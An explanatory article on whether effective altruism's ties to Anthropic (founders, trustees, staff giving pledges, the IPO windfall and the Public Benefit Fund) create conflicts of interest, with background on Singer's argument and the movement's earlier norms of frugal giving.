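# Money, status and influence: concerns within effective altruism about its ties to Anthropic

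## What connects effective altruism to Anthropic?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that builds Claude, a family of AI models. Many of Anthropic's founders and early staff came from the movement or sympathised with it, and the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made them rich. Some effective altruists fear that the donations they expect from these people, along with the pay and status Anthropic offers, will weaken the movement's standards and bias its judgement of AI companies. Others attribute the fear to nostalgia, or expect the money to do great good.

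### The movement and the company

Effective altruism took shape about fifteen years ago and has no leader. Its followers compare ways of spending money or a career by how much good each is likely to do. This has led them to causes as different as malaria nets, animal welfare and the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, he said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money.

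GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, researches charities and recommends a small number of them, mostly ones that protect children in poor countries from malaria and other diseases. Giving What We Can runs a public pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away the Facebook fortune. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, which originally decided where Good Ventures' money should go. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, now advises other large donors too, and is the largest grantmaker linked to the movement. It was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient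 Giving.

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now Anthropic's chief executive and president. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported from interviews with former employees that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some interviewees also said that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played a part. Anthropic hired people who already shared its concern about safety. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, which had come to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

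### People and early investors

Dario Amodei's connection to effective altruism predates the movement's name. The New York Times, in an investigation published on 5 November 2026, traced it to 2008 and to GiveWell. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, a hostile commentary that summarises the investigation, Shultz (2026) describes a guest post Amodei wrote for GiveWell's blog in 2010. Amodei was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked against tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned at first towards the tuberculosis group, reasoning that an adult's death is perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, but later changed his mind. Shultz finds this reasoning repellent. Effective altruists consider it ordinary good practice, since a donor who gives to one group has already ranked the two, even if not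 explicitly.

The fullest list of ties comes from *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. burner2 noted that Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He also shared a house with Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano while Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The documented record shows that Amodei was an early donor, pledger and adviser, and a friend of one of the movement's main organisers, which is narrower than AFP's description of him as a key figure in the movement's early days.

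Karnofsky is the strongest single link. He co-founded the movement's best-known charity evaluator and its largest grantmaker, and married Daniela Amodei in 2017. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he led work on the February 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy on the safety measures it takes as its models grow more capable. The marriage is relevant because, from 2021, Anthropic's president was married to a founder of a grantmaker that paid for much of the work on AI safety.

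Other ties are looser. Jack Clark, another co-founder, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early, both signed the pledge. The co-founder Ben Mann wrote a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". According to Shultz's summary, the Times also reported that other future co-founders showed a strong interest in the movement when they lived together in San Francisco. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, but a small fraction of Anthropic's workforce, which had passed 5,000 by November. No one has published a count of how many employees regard themselves as effective altruists.

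Money went from the movement to Anthropic before anyone expected any to come back. According to burner2, three of the people who have historically been the movement's largest funders invested early in the company: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype) and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and who was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz matters most for what follows, because his fortune funds Coefficient Giving and he also had a stake in a company that its grantees study and criticise.

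Despite these ties, much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with effective altruism, according to an Anthropic employee who took part in the forum discussion. That opposition has since grown in the neighbouring AI safety community. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

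### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The most formal tie was through Anthropic's unusual governance. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove them, so directors have reason to put shareholders first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit but doesn't by itself give anyone other than shareholders power over the board. The company therefore created a trust to hold some of that power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic's board picked the original five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors in consultation with the company.

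It is hard to tell from outside how much power this amounts to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, before the listing, the trust elected four of seven directors, and one of those four seats was empty. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, gives the same figure and adds that the trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic's own description mentions only a right to notice of certain major actions. It also says that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

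Membership has changed a good deal, and older accounts of who sits on the trust are now wrong.

| Date | Trustees |
|---|---|
| 2023, at the start | Neil Buddy Shah (Clinton Health Access Initiative, chair), Kanika Bahl (Evidence Action), Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center), Jason Matheny (RAND Corporation), Zachary Robinson (Effective Ventures US) |
| March 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
| 21 October 2026 | Shah (chair), Ben Bernanke (former chair of the US Federal Reserve), Richard Fontaine (Center for a New American Security), Christopher Stubbs (Harvard astrophysicist), one vacancy |

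In March 2025 all three trustees had links to the movement, though Bahl's is debatable. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, and Bahl led a global health charity that GiveWell had long supported. Lorenzo Buonanno, replying to burner2, objected that Bahl had worked in global health since before the movement existed, and that taking a funder's money does not make someone part of the funder's community. He conceded that the link was stronger than he had first thought, since Open Philanthropy had apparently been her charity's main funder for years.

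Robinson's position was the clearest overlap, because he headed the movement's central support organisation while also helping to choose the directors of an AI company. The overlap ended in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that his term and Bahl's were over. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) gave the latest list of trustees on 21 October. Only one of them, Shah, who is still the chair, has had a career in the movement's institutions. The claim that effective altruists control Anthropic's board through the trust fitted 2025 but is now out of date.

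The newer trustees show that a conflict of interest can arise without any tie to effective altruism. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). When it appointed Bernanke in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees own no equity in the company. That rule removes the conflict that ownership would create, but a trustee may still have an interest in a future job there. No published evidence suggests that Cuéllar's judgement as a trustee suffered.

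### The 2025 dispute over candour

In March 2025 the magazine Wired asked Anthropic's leaders about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism", said she did not identify with the terminology, and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". On 30 March burner2 compared these remarks with the list of ties and called the remarks dishonest. In the replies, burner2 explained that a reader who knew nothing of the history would picture an ordinary technology firm with a few effective altruists in the cafeteria. burner2 added that being evasive about facts so easy to check made the company harder to trust when more was at stake.

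The clearest evidence came from a commenter, Nick Laing, who quoted the website for the Amodei–Karnofsky wedding. The couple wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism" and asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended. Several people thought it unfair to cite a wedding page. Others answered that the views of someone who runs a leading AI company are of public interest, and that a site open to hundreds of guests is hardly private.

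Buonanno gave the fullest defence. He separated belonging to a social community from wanting to do good, and argued that Amodei and Askell had disclaimed only the first. He added that the pledges were more than ten years old and that the early investors were disclosed in the Wired article itself. He compared the case to a founder who had once been Catholic, had raised money from Catholics and had hired some, but could truthfully say years later that the firm was not a Catholic company. Lukas Gloor replied that nobody minded people changing what they call themselves, and that the trouble was the clumsy attempt to play down a past association. The Anthropic employee, who identifies as an effective altruist, took a middle view, describing the company as far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm but far less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee would not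 have said what Amodei and Askell said, but thought the printed quotations were misleading in isolation.

Askell made a similar point in a January 2026 post that Gloor copied into the thread. She said that her remark was true and that the journalist had cut the longer, better explanation it came from. This is plausible, and it weakens the case against her, since she had never denied her own ties. Daniela Amodei's words are harder to defend. She could argue that "not the expert" is literally true, since her husband is an expert, but the phrase tells the reader very little about her company's relation to the movement. Even so, two short quotations from one article cannot show that Anthropic had a policy of concealing its ties. Dario Amodei had been more open in 2023, when he told a New York Times podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot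 of it".

### Why a conflict of interest is not misconduct

Openness about these ties matters because readers can't allow for a tie they don't know about. Jason, another commenter in the thread, described the underlying problem as a conflict of interest. He wrote that it is a little awkward to say a movement has one, but that one exists when its members believe their allies hold vast wealth in a single company and hope those allies will spend it on the movement's aims.

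The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article written for medicine by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose that the judgement ought to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the validity of the research for a scientist. Secondary interests include income, but also prestige, power and loyalty to friends and family.

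On this definition, a conflict of interest arises from someone's situation and doesn't require misconduct. A researcher whose spouse owns Anthropic shares has a conflict as soon as she begins to assess the company's safety claims, even if her assessment turns out to be fair. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, since charities need donors and people are entitled to salaries and friends. But it may influence a person's judgment too much. Outsiders can seldom tell how much influence it has, because they see the person's circumstances and not their motives, and often the person can't tell either. Transformer's article is a small example of an ordinary conflict. It discussed the influence of Coefficient Giving, the publication's main funder, and disclosed that funding to readers.

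Under this definition, only some people in effective altruism have a conflict. Someone who evaluates AI models, advises legislators on AI or recommends jobs to graduates has to judge Anthropic, while a charity worker who distributes bed nets may receive money from its staff without ever having to do so. Jason said he would not treat the movement as a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, Moskovitz's software company, given where its money had come from. But he thought those conflicts did little harm because, unlike AI, neither subject was part of the movement's work.

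Money is the most visible of the three concerns in the present argument. Organisations that hope for gifts from Anthropic's employees may soften what they publish about the company or avoid starting work that would annoy it. An expected gift can have the same effect as one already received. Jason added that the damage occurs even if nobody gives way, because an informed outsider, such as a legislator, will reasonably discount advice from people who may receive such gifts. Those people must then show that their advice is sound.

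Status can influence individuals even when no gift is involved. A job at Anthropic brings high pay, interesting colleagues and a sense of being near the centre of events. If the people a community most admires work there, younger members may come to want the same things, and may find it harder than before to live frugally or criticise the company openly. The three recruiters at the February conference were doing normal work, but they were also offering the most sought-after jobs in the field to people who might otherwise have joined organisations that monitor the company.

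The movement has influenced Anthropic's decisions through Karnofsky's work on the Responsible Scaling Policy and through the trustees of 2025, and many effective altruists regard that as a success. Influence can also run the other way, if people at the company come to decide which safety organisations grow and which research looks sensible. The extreme case is capture, in which an overseer can no longer act against the interests of those it oversees, even if nobody intended this. Capture does not require payment. Transformer observed that many of the independent organisations that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with the company's staff, and a ban on gifts would not change that.

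## How much money is involved, and who decides where it goes?

Anthropic, its seven co-founders and its staff have promised to give away shares worth about $248 billion at the IPO price. The co-founders account for $112 billion of this, and they are free to change their minds. A fund that Anthropic owns holds another $70 billion. The other $66 billion is made up of shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching contributions. Employees have the most say over this last part, so it is the most likely to reach causes that effective altruists favour. Little of the money can move before spring 2027, and the value of all of it depends on the share price.

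### The IPO and the lock-up

Anthropic set the price for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock market, at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, a Fortune article, that the company had marketed the shares at $70 to $78, and that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has committed to issue but has not yet issued, such as those owed to staff.

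The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. By the close on 23 November they had fallen to $87.64, about 5.6% above the IPO price.

The IPO made founders and staff rich on paper but gave them little cash. Of the 980 million shares in the offering, Anthropic sold 956 million, while existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million, for about $2 billion. The underwriting banks then bought another 147 million shares, and seven technology companies bought stock in a private sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion, of which the company expects to keep about $117 billion. Investors who bought in the public offering own only about one share in sixteen, so trading in a small fraction of the shares sets the price for all of them.

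Most other shareholders are under a lock-up, a period after an IPO in which insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. For most of them it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, but some of their shares may be eligible for release after about 180 days. Pollard (2026) noted in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a report for the Associated Press, that the restriction covers gifts as well as sales for many employees, so they cannot give most of their stock to a charity now and let the charity wait to sell it.

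In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, the first such opportunity, according to Transformer. Buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, since many expected the company to become worth far more.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Transformer also calls Ben Mann a co-founder, but he is not one of the seven. Pollard valued the pledges at $112 billion at the IPO price, which implies that the seven own about $140 billion of stock, or $20 billion each on average.

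In March 2026, Transformer estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. It used Forbes's estimate that each of the seven co-founders held roughly 1.8% of Anthropic, which private investors then valued at $380 billion. Four-fifths of each holding came to about $5.4 billion. The company's valuation has since roughly quadrupled, but the estimate of the pledge has only tripled, which implies an average holding of about 1.3%. Either the founders' portion shrank as Anthropic issued shares to new investors, or Forbes's estimate was too high.

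Canelakes found that Anthropic stated in its registration statement, filed before the IPO, that the founders' pledges are not legally binding. The company called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

Little is known about the causes Anthropic's co-founders have in mind. Kaplan has recalled that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed on a car journey how to investigate thoroughly which charities do the most good. That is close to the founding idea of effective altruism. More recently, however, Pollard reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. GiveWell would be unlikely to favour such a gift, because American children are rich by world standards.

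### Why the founders keep control

Unlike most founders, Anthropic's can give away most of their shares without giving up their voting power, because the company has separated votes from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that preceded the IPO, describes a single "Class F" share held by a company whose only members are the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and no claim on profits.

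The founders can therefore give away 80% of their own stock, or even all of it, and still cast a majority of those votes. They lose this control only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, even though the trust fills all but three of the board seats and the shareholders' general vote fills only those three. He also concluded that the founders will in practice run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

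Charities that receive shares may get no influence over the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, filed with the registration statement, that allow Dario Amodei to vote the shares of two charities. The charities still benefit if the share price rises. So the founders' giving would greatly reduce their personal financial interest in Anthropic, which matters for judging their motives, but it would not make the company answerable to anyone new.

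### Staff pledges and the company match

Employees give through a programme in which they pledge part of their equity in the company and Anthropic adds shares of its own. About half the staff take part, according to Canelakes. TechCrunch estimated that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, at $95 a share. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the average would be almost $9 million per participant. Early staff probably account for most of the total, because they received their shares when the company was worth far less.

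The match depends on when an employee joined. In its 2022 job advertisements, Anthropic offered to match each share an employee gave with three more, on up to half of the employee's equity. For people hired from 2025, the company reportedly cut the match to one-to-one on up to a quarter, while earlier staff seem to have kept their original terms.

The difference is large. An employee who joined by 2024 and gives half of $10 million in stock sends $5 million to charity. Anthropic adds $15 million, so charity receives $20 million. An employee who joined later and gives a quarter of the same amount of stock sends $2.5 million, which Anthropic matches, so charity receives $5 million. The first employee keeps $5 million and the second keeps $7.5 million.

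Tax lowers the real cost of giving shares. The reference website Longterm Wiki estimates that a Californian who sells shares that have risen greatly in value loses about 37% of the proceeds to tax. Someone who gives the shares directly to charity owes nothing on them. At that 37% rate, the first employee's $5 million gift would have been worth only about $3.2 million as spending money, which is still a very large amount to give up.

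TechCrunch expected the company to add about $53 billion to the $23 billion of pledges, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. For the average to be that high, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the three-to-one match. Most of this money therefore comes from people who joined by 2024, when the company and effective altruism had closer ties than they do now.

Other shareholders bear the cost of the match because Anthropic pays it in new "Class N" shares, each of which slightly reduces everyone else's portion of the company. These shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's figures for prospective investors included a non-cash expense showing how much these donations would cost them.

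Many employees use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that lets donors advise when and to whom their donations are paid out. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy. Once employees put shares in the account, they cannot take them back, even if their values or circumstances change, so a pledge at this stage is far more binding than the founders' promise. But the law sets no annual minimum for payments from these accounts, so the money can stay there for years.

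Employees, rather than Anthropic, propose the recipients. Longterm Wiki reports that the company's matching shares go to whatever cause the employee chooses, though the site is a secondary source and its account dates from well before the IPO. If the account is right, thousands of individual employees, and not the company, decide where the matching shares go.

Anthropic has encouraged this giving from early on. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), a sceptical column, reports a former employee's recollection of being asked at his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares. One person's recollection cannot establish that this was company policy, and it concerns the early years. If interviewers regularly asked this question, it would have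 favoured applicants who were committed to giving and some who merely knew what to say. Some of the pledges would then be less spontaneous than they look.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026 and has put 846.8 million shares into it. These shares were 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis at the end of June, and were worth about $74 billion at the close on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may, but need not, contribute a further 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, so the first such contribution could come at about $124.50 a share and be worth around $45 billion.

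Anthropic still controls the shares, because the fund is a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Anthropic said it preferred this to a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form of an American charity, because it wanted to move freely between different kinds of giving. Unlike a private foundation in the United States, a limited liability company does not have to pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year or publish an annual return. Anthropic has promised more detail about how it will govern the fund, but has not announced who will choose the recipients or when payments will begin. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may have some indirect influence through the directors it elects.

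Anthropic's examples of possible uses for the fund include large donations to established nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. These plans neither commit the fund to effective altruism's causes nor exclude them.

Anthropic's other recent giving has been fairly conventional. It pledged $50 million through the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two organisations that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme. It has also committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. These gifts are a better guide to what the company itself may support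 than its founders' views from 2010 are.

### Adding up the promises

The most widely repeated total, TechCrunch's $156 billion, leaves out the founders' pledge, as Canelakes states. At $95 a share, the fund's 846.8 million shares are worth about $80 billion. Staff pledges of $23 billion and matching stock of $53 billion bring the total to $156 billion without anything from the founders. The founders' $112 billion can therefore be added without counting any shares twice, provided that both figures use the same share price.

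| Source of the shares | Value at $83 | Value at $87.64 | Who chooses the recipients | Can the giver withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $118 billion | Each founder | Yes |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | Anthropic, by a process not yet public | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | $21 billion | Each employee, as adviser to a fund | Not once the shares are in a donor-advised fund |
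| Company match | $46 billion | $49 billion | Reportedly the employee | Depends on the employee's gift |
| Total | $248 billion | $262 billion | | |

Canelakes compared the total without the founders' pledge, $144 billion at the later price, to the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. It is nearly a quarter as much, but it is held in shares that donors may spend over decades. Pollard cited an annual estimate, which is easier to compare with yearly giving. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That would be about 6% of what Americans gave in 2025, though her figure covers several companies and predates Anthropic's IPO.

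The sums look much larger when compared with the movement's own budgets. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism itself. The founders' pledge alone is worth about fourteen times that amount.

### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit.

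No known foundation filing gives a value for the stake, and any estimate made without such a record is a guess. American private foundations list their investments in annual returns, so the stake might eventually appear in one if the nonprofit is a private foundation. Other charities don't have to itemise their holdings in the same way. Even a filing for 2025 would give an outdated value, because the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. Calculating the stake's present worth would require the number of shares.

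If the spokesperson's account is right, the transfer ended Moskovitz and Tuna's personal financial interest in Anthropic, though it may not have ended their charitable interest. A nonprofit that holds Anthropic stock has more to give away when the company does well, and the public does not know whether the couple advise this nonprofit or whether any of its money will pass through Coefficient Giving.

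### Doubts about the money

The share price is the most immediate reason for caution. TechCrunch's total fell by $12 billion in four days because the share price dropped, although no one had broken a promise. When the lock-ups end, far more stock could come onto the market than investors have traded so far, and heavy selling, including by charities, might push the price down further. Transformer also suggested that a collapse in AI shares could wipe out much of the expected giving.

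Effective altruists lost promised grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation when FTX collapsed, and charities that had already received money faced demands to return it. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a team at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts from Anthropic's staff, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. Charities might still receive less than they hoped for.

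Donors may also give late or lose interest. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI's new donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, said very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy. But he expected the founders to follow through eventually, as did the philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism. Émile Torres, another critic, was less confident and pointed to "value drift", the tendency of people's ideals to weaken over time. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, whose business depends on the younger generation giving, believes it is already doing so.

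These doubts apply least to shares already in donor-advised funds, because the donors can no longer spend them on themselves. They apply most to the founders' pledge, which is revocable and has the longest lock-up. This difference is important for anyone planning a charity's budget, but news reports tend to present the two side by side.

It is also uncertain whether the money will go to effective altruism's causes. Transformer judged that the movement would inevitably have an outsized influence on employees' giving. The movement has experienced advisers ready to help people who lack the time to research charities themselves, including Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, which invites donors of more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected "considerably more future funding for this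 kind of work". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he did not expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

But most of Anthropic's current staff joined after the company had grown well beyond its early circle, and using a generous matching scheme does not make someone an effective altruist. An employee can use the match for a university, a church or a local school. Pollard counts the Wild Animal Initiative, a research funder, among the likely beneficiaries. Its head, Cameron Meyer Shorb, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes but has so far connected with only a couple of Anthropic employees. Public records do not show how employees divide their gifts among causes.

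Even a small fraction of this money would be a large sum for the movement. If only a tenth of the staff pledges and matching shares went to effective altruist causes, and donors spread the money over ten years, those causes would receive about $700 million a year at the 23 November share price. Coefficient Giving has directed roughly that much in an average year since 2014.

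## What did effective altruism ask of its members before?

Effective altruism grew out of an argument that people in rich countries should give away most of their money, but it never required its members to do so. People who take its best-known pledge promise 10% of their income, and surveys suggest most members gave less. A minority gave far more and lived frugally, and their example shaped what members expected of one another. Before Anthropic's staff became rich, those expectations had already weakened once, in 2021 and 2022, when the movement received money from a cryptocurrency fortune.

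### Singer's argument

In November 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, needed food, shelter and medical care. Donors had given about £65 million, but a year's relief would cost £464 million. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that this response was unjustifiable.

Peter Singer began by assuming that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then argued that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a more moderate principle, that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even the moderate principle implies that someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because saving the child would require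 only the trivial sacrifice of getting their clothes muddy.

Singer next argued that neither distance nor the number of other possible helpers reduces the duty. A child ten thousand miles away matters as much as a neighbour's child, and aid workers can deliver help to either. He rejected the argument that nobody owes more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in a similar position gave that much. This would follow, he answered, only if everyone else gave £5, and they don't.

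Singer concluded that it is wrong for people to buy clothes they don't need when the money could relieve a famine. He denied that giving to famine relief is "supererogatory", the philosophical term for acts that are good to do but not wrong to omit, although most people would call such a gift generous.

The strong version of the principle requires people to give until another gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer accepted that this would leave a donor in almost the same material circumstances as a refugee, and he thought it was correct. He included the moderate version to show that even a principle nobody could reasonably deny would change how people live. In a later postscript, he conceded that the moderate version is too weak, because people can avoid the duty to give by insisting that fashionable clothes matter morally.

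Effective altruists often estimate that about $5,000 can save a life. Under the strong principle, an engineer who earns $200,000 a year would have to weigh every $5,000 she keeps against somebody's life, and a holiday or a newer car would not justify keeping it. She could keep what she needs to do her job well, since Singer allowed that people who exhaust themselves become less useful. Under the moderate principle, she could also keep money for anything she sincerely considers morally significant, such as her children's education, and would give up the rest. Two engineers on the same salary could therefore owe very different amounts if they sincerely disagreed about what is morally significant.

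The usual objection is that the argument asks people to sacrifice too much. The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson gave a practical version of it, holding that a moral code must stay within reach of ordinary people, or they will stop following it. Singer replied that what people find possible depends heavily on what those around them do. A proposal to give away half of one's income sounds absurd where a rich man who gives 5% seems very generous, but it might not elsewhere. If he is right, a community can make large gifts easier by treating them as normal, and harder again by admiring something else.

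Other critics deny that the duty exists. Davis (2024) argued that someone who gives up something priceless to save something equally priceless to another person goes beyond duty. In *Care and demandingness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the point, which favours Singer, that the expense of meeting a need does not show that the need is small. A patient who will lose their legs without an expensive treatment can't infer from the price that losing them isn't so bad. This is a good reply to people who play down distant suffering because taking it seriously would demand a lot of them, but it does not answer Davis, who can agree that the need is enormous and still deny that the engineer owes nearly everything she has.

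### Pledges, careers and salaries

Singer's essay inspired two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, to start Giving What We Can in November 2009, and Singer was one of its first members. They asked for much less than he had. Members promise to give at least 10% of their income until they retire to the organisations they believe can use it best. The group still explains the essay to newcomers, but its explanation, *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, warns that taking the drowning child example too literally can lead to guilt and eventually inaction.

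Members who want to give more can take the Further Pledge, a promise to give away everything above a fixed living allowance. Giving What We Can's *The Further Pledge* describes someone who chooses to live on $20,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. She adds $5,000 for costs that don't count towards the allowance, such as supporting children or elderly relatives, essential work expenses and old debts. She needs about $30,000 before tax to cover both, and donates everything she earns above that, including any pay rise.

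Ord took the Further Pledge when he co-founded Giving What We Can. Few people have followed him, and the group says it does not push anyone to. When 10,737 people had taken the 10% pledge, the group counted 50 Further Pledges, fewer than one for every 200.

Some members practised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Jeff Kaufman, now at SecureBio, did this at a large technology company until mid-2022. In a May 2026 post carried by the EA Forum Podcast (2026), he wrote that since moving to a nonprofit he has given a larger fraction of a smaller income. Bankman-Fried became the best-known example. MacAskill had introduced him to the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2012.

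People who worked for the movement's own charities accepted low pay. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people worked in the poorly lit basement of an Oxford estate agent, where lunch was cheap baguettes and plain hummus every day. The Centre for Effective Altruism's first salaries were £15,000 a year before tax, and it could pay them only because MacAskill had lent it his life savings of £7,000. Julia Wise, a prison social worker, gave one of its first large gifts, $10,000, which was a significant fraction of her annual salary.

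A few people came close to living by Singer's strong principle. MacAskill described a Christian effective altruist who worked for a technology company, lived in a van on its campus and gave away everything above $3,000 a year. MacAskill called such commitments worth celebrating, but thought they were the wrong choice for most people.

### A movement that requires no sacrifice

Alongside this frugal culture, some of the same people argued that the movement should ask for little or nothing. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then using the findings to try to improve the world. The definition sets no minimum sacrifice, so a billionaire who gives away 1% of her wealth after careful research is practising effective altruism. It does require comparing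 options, which excludes someone who gives everything to the nearest appeal without considering others. One advantage is that people who reject Singer's moral theory can still join.

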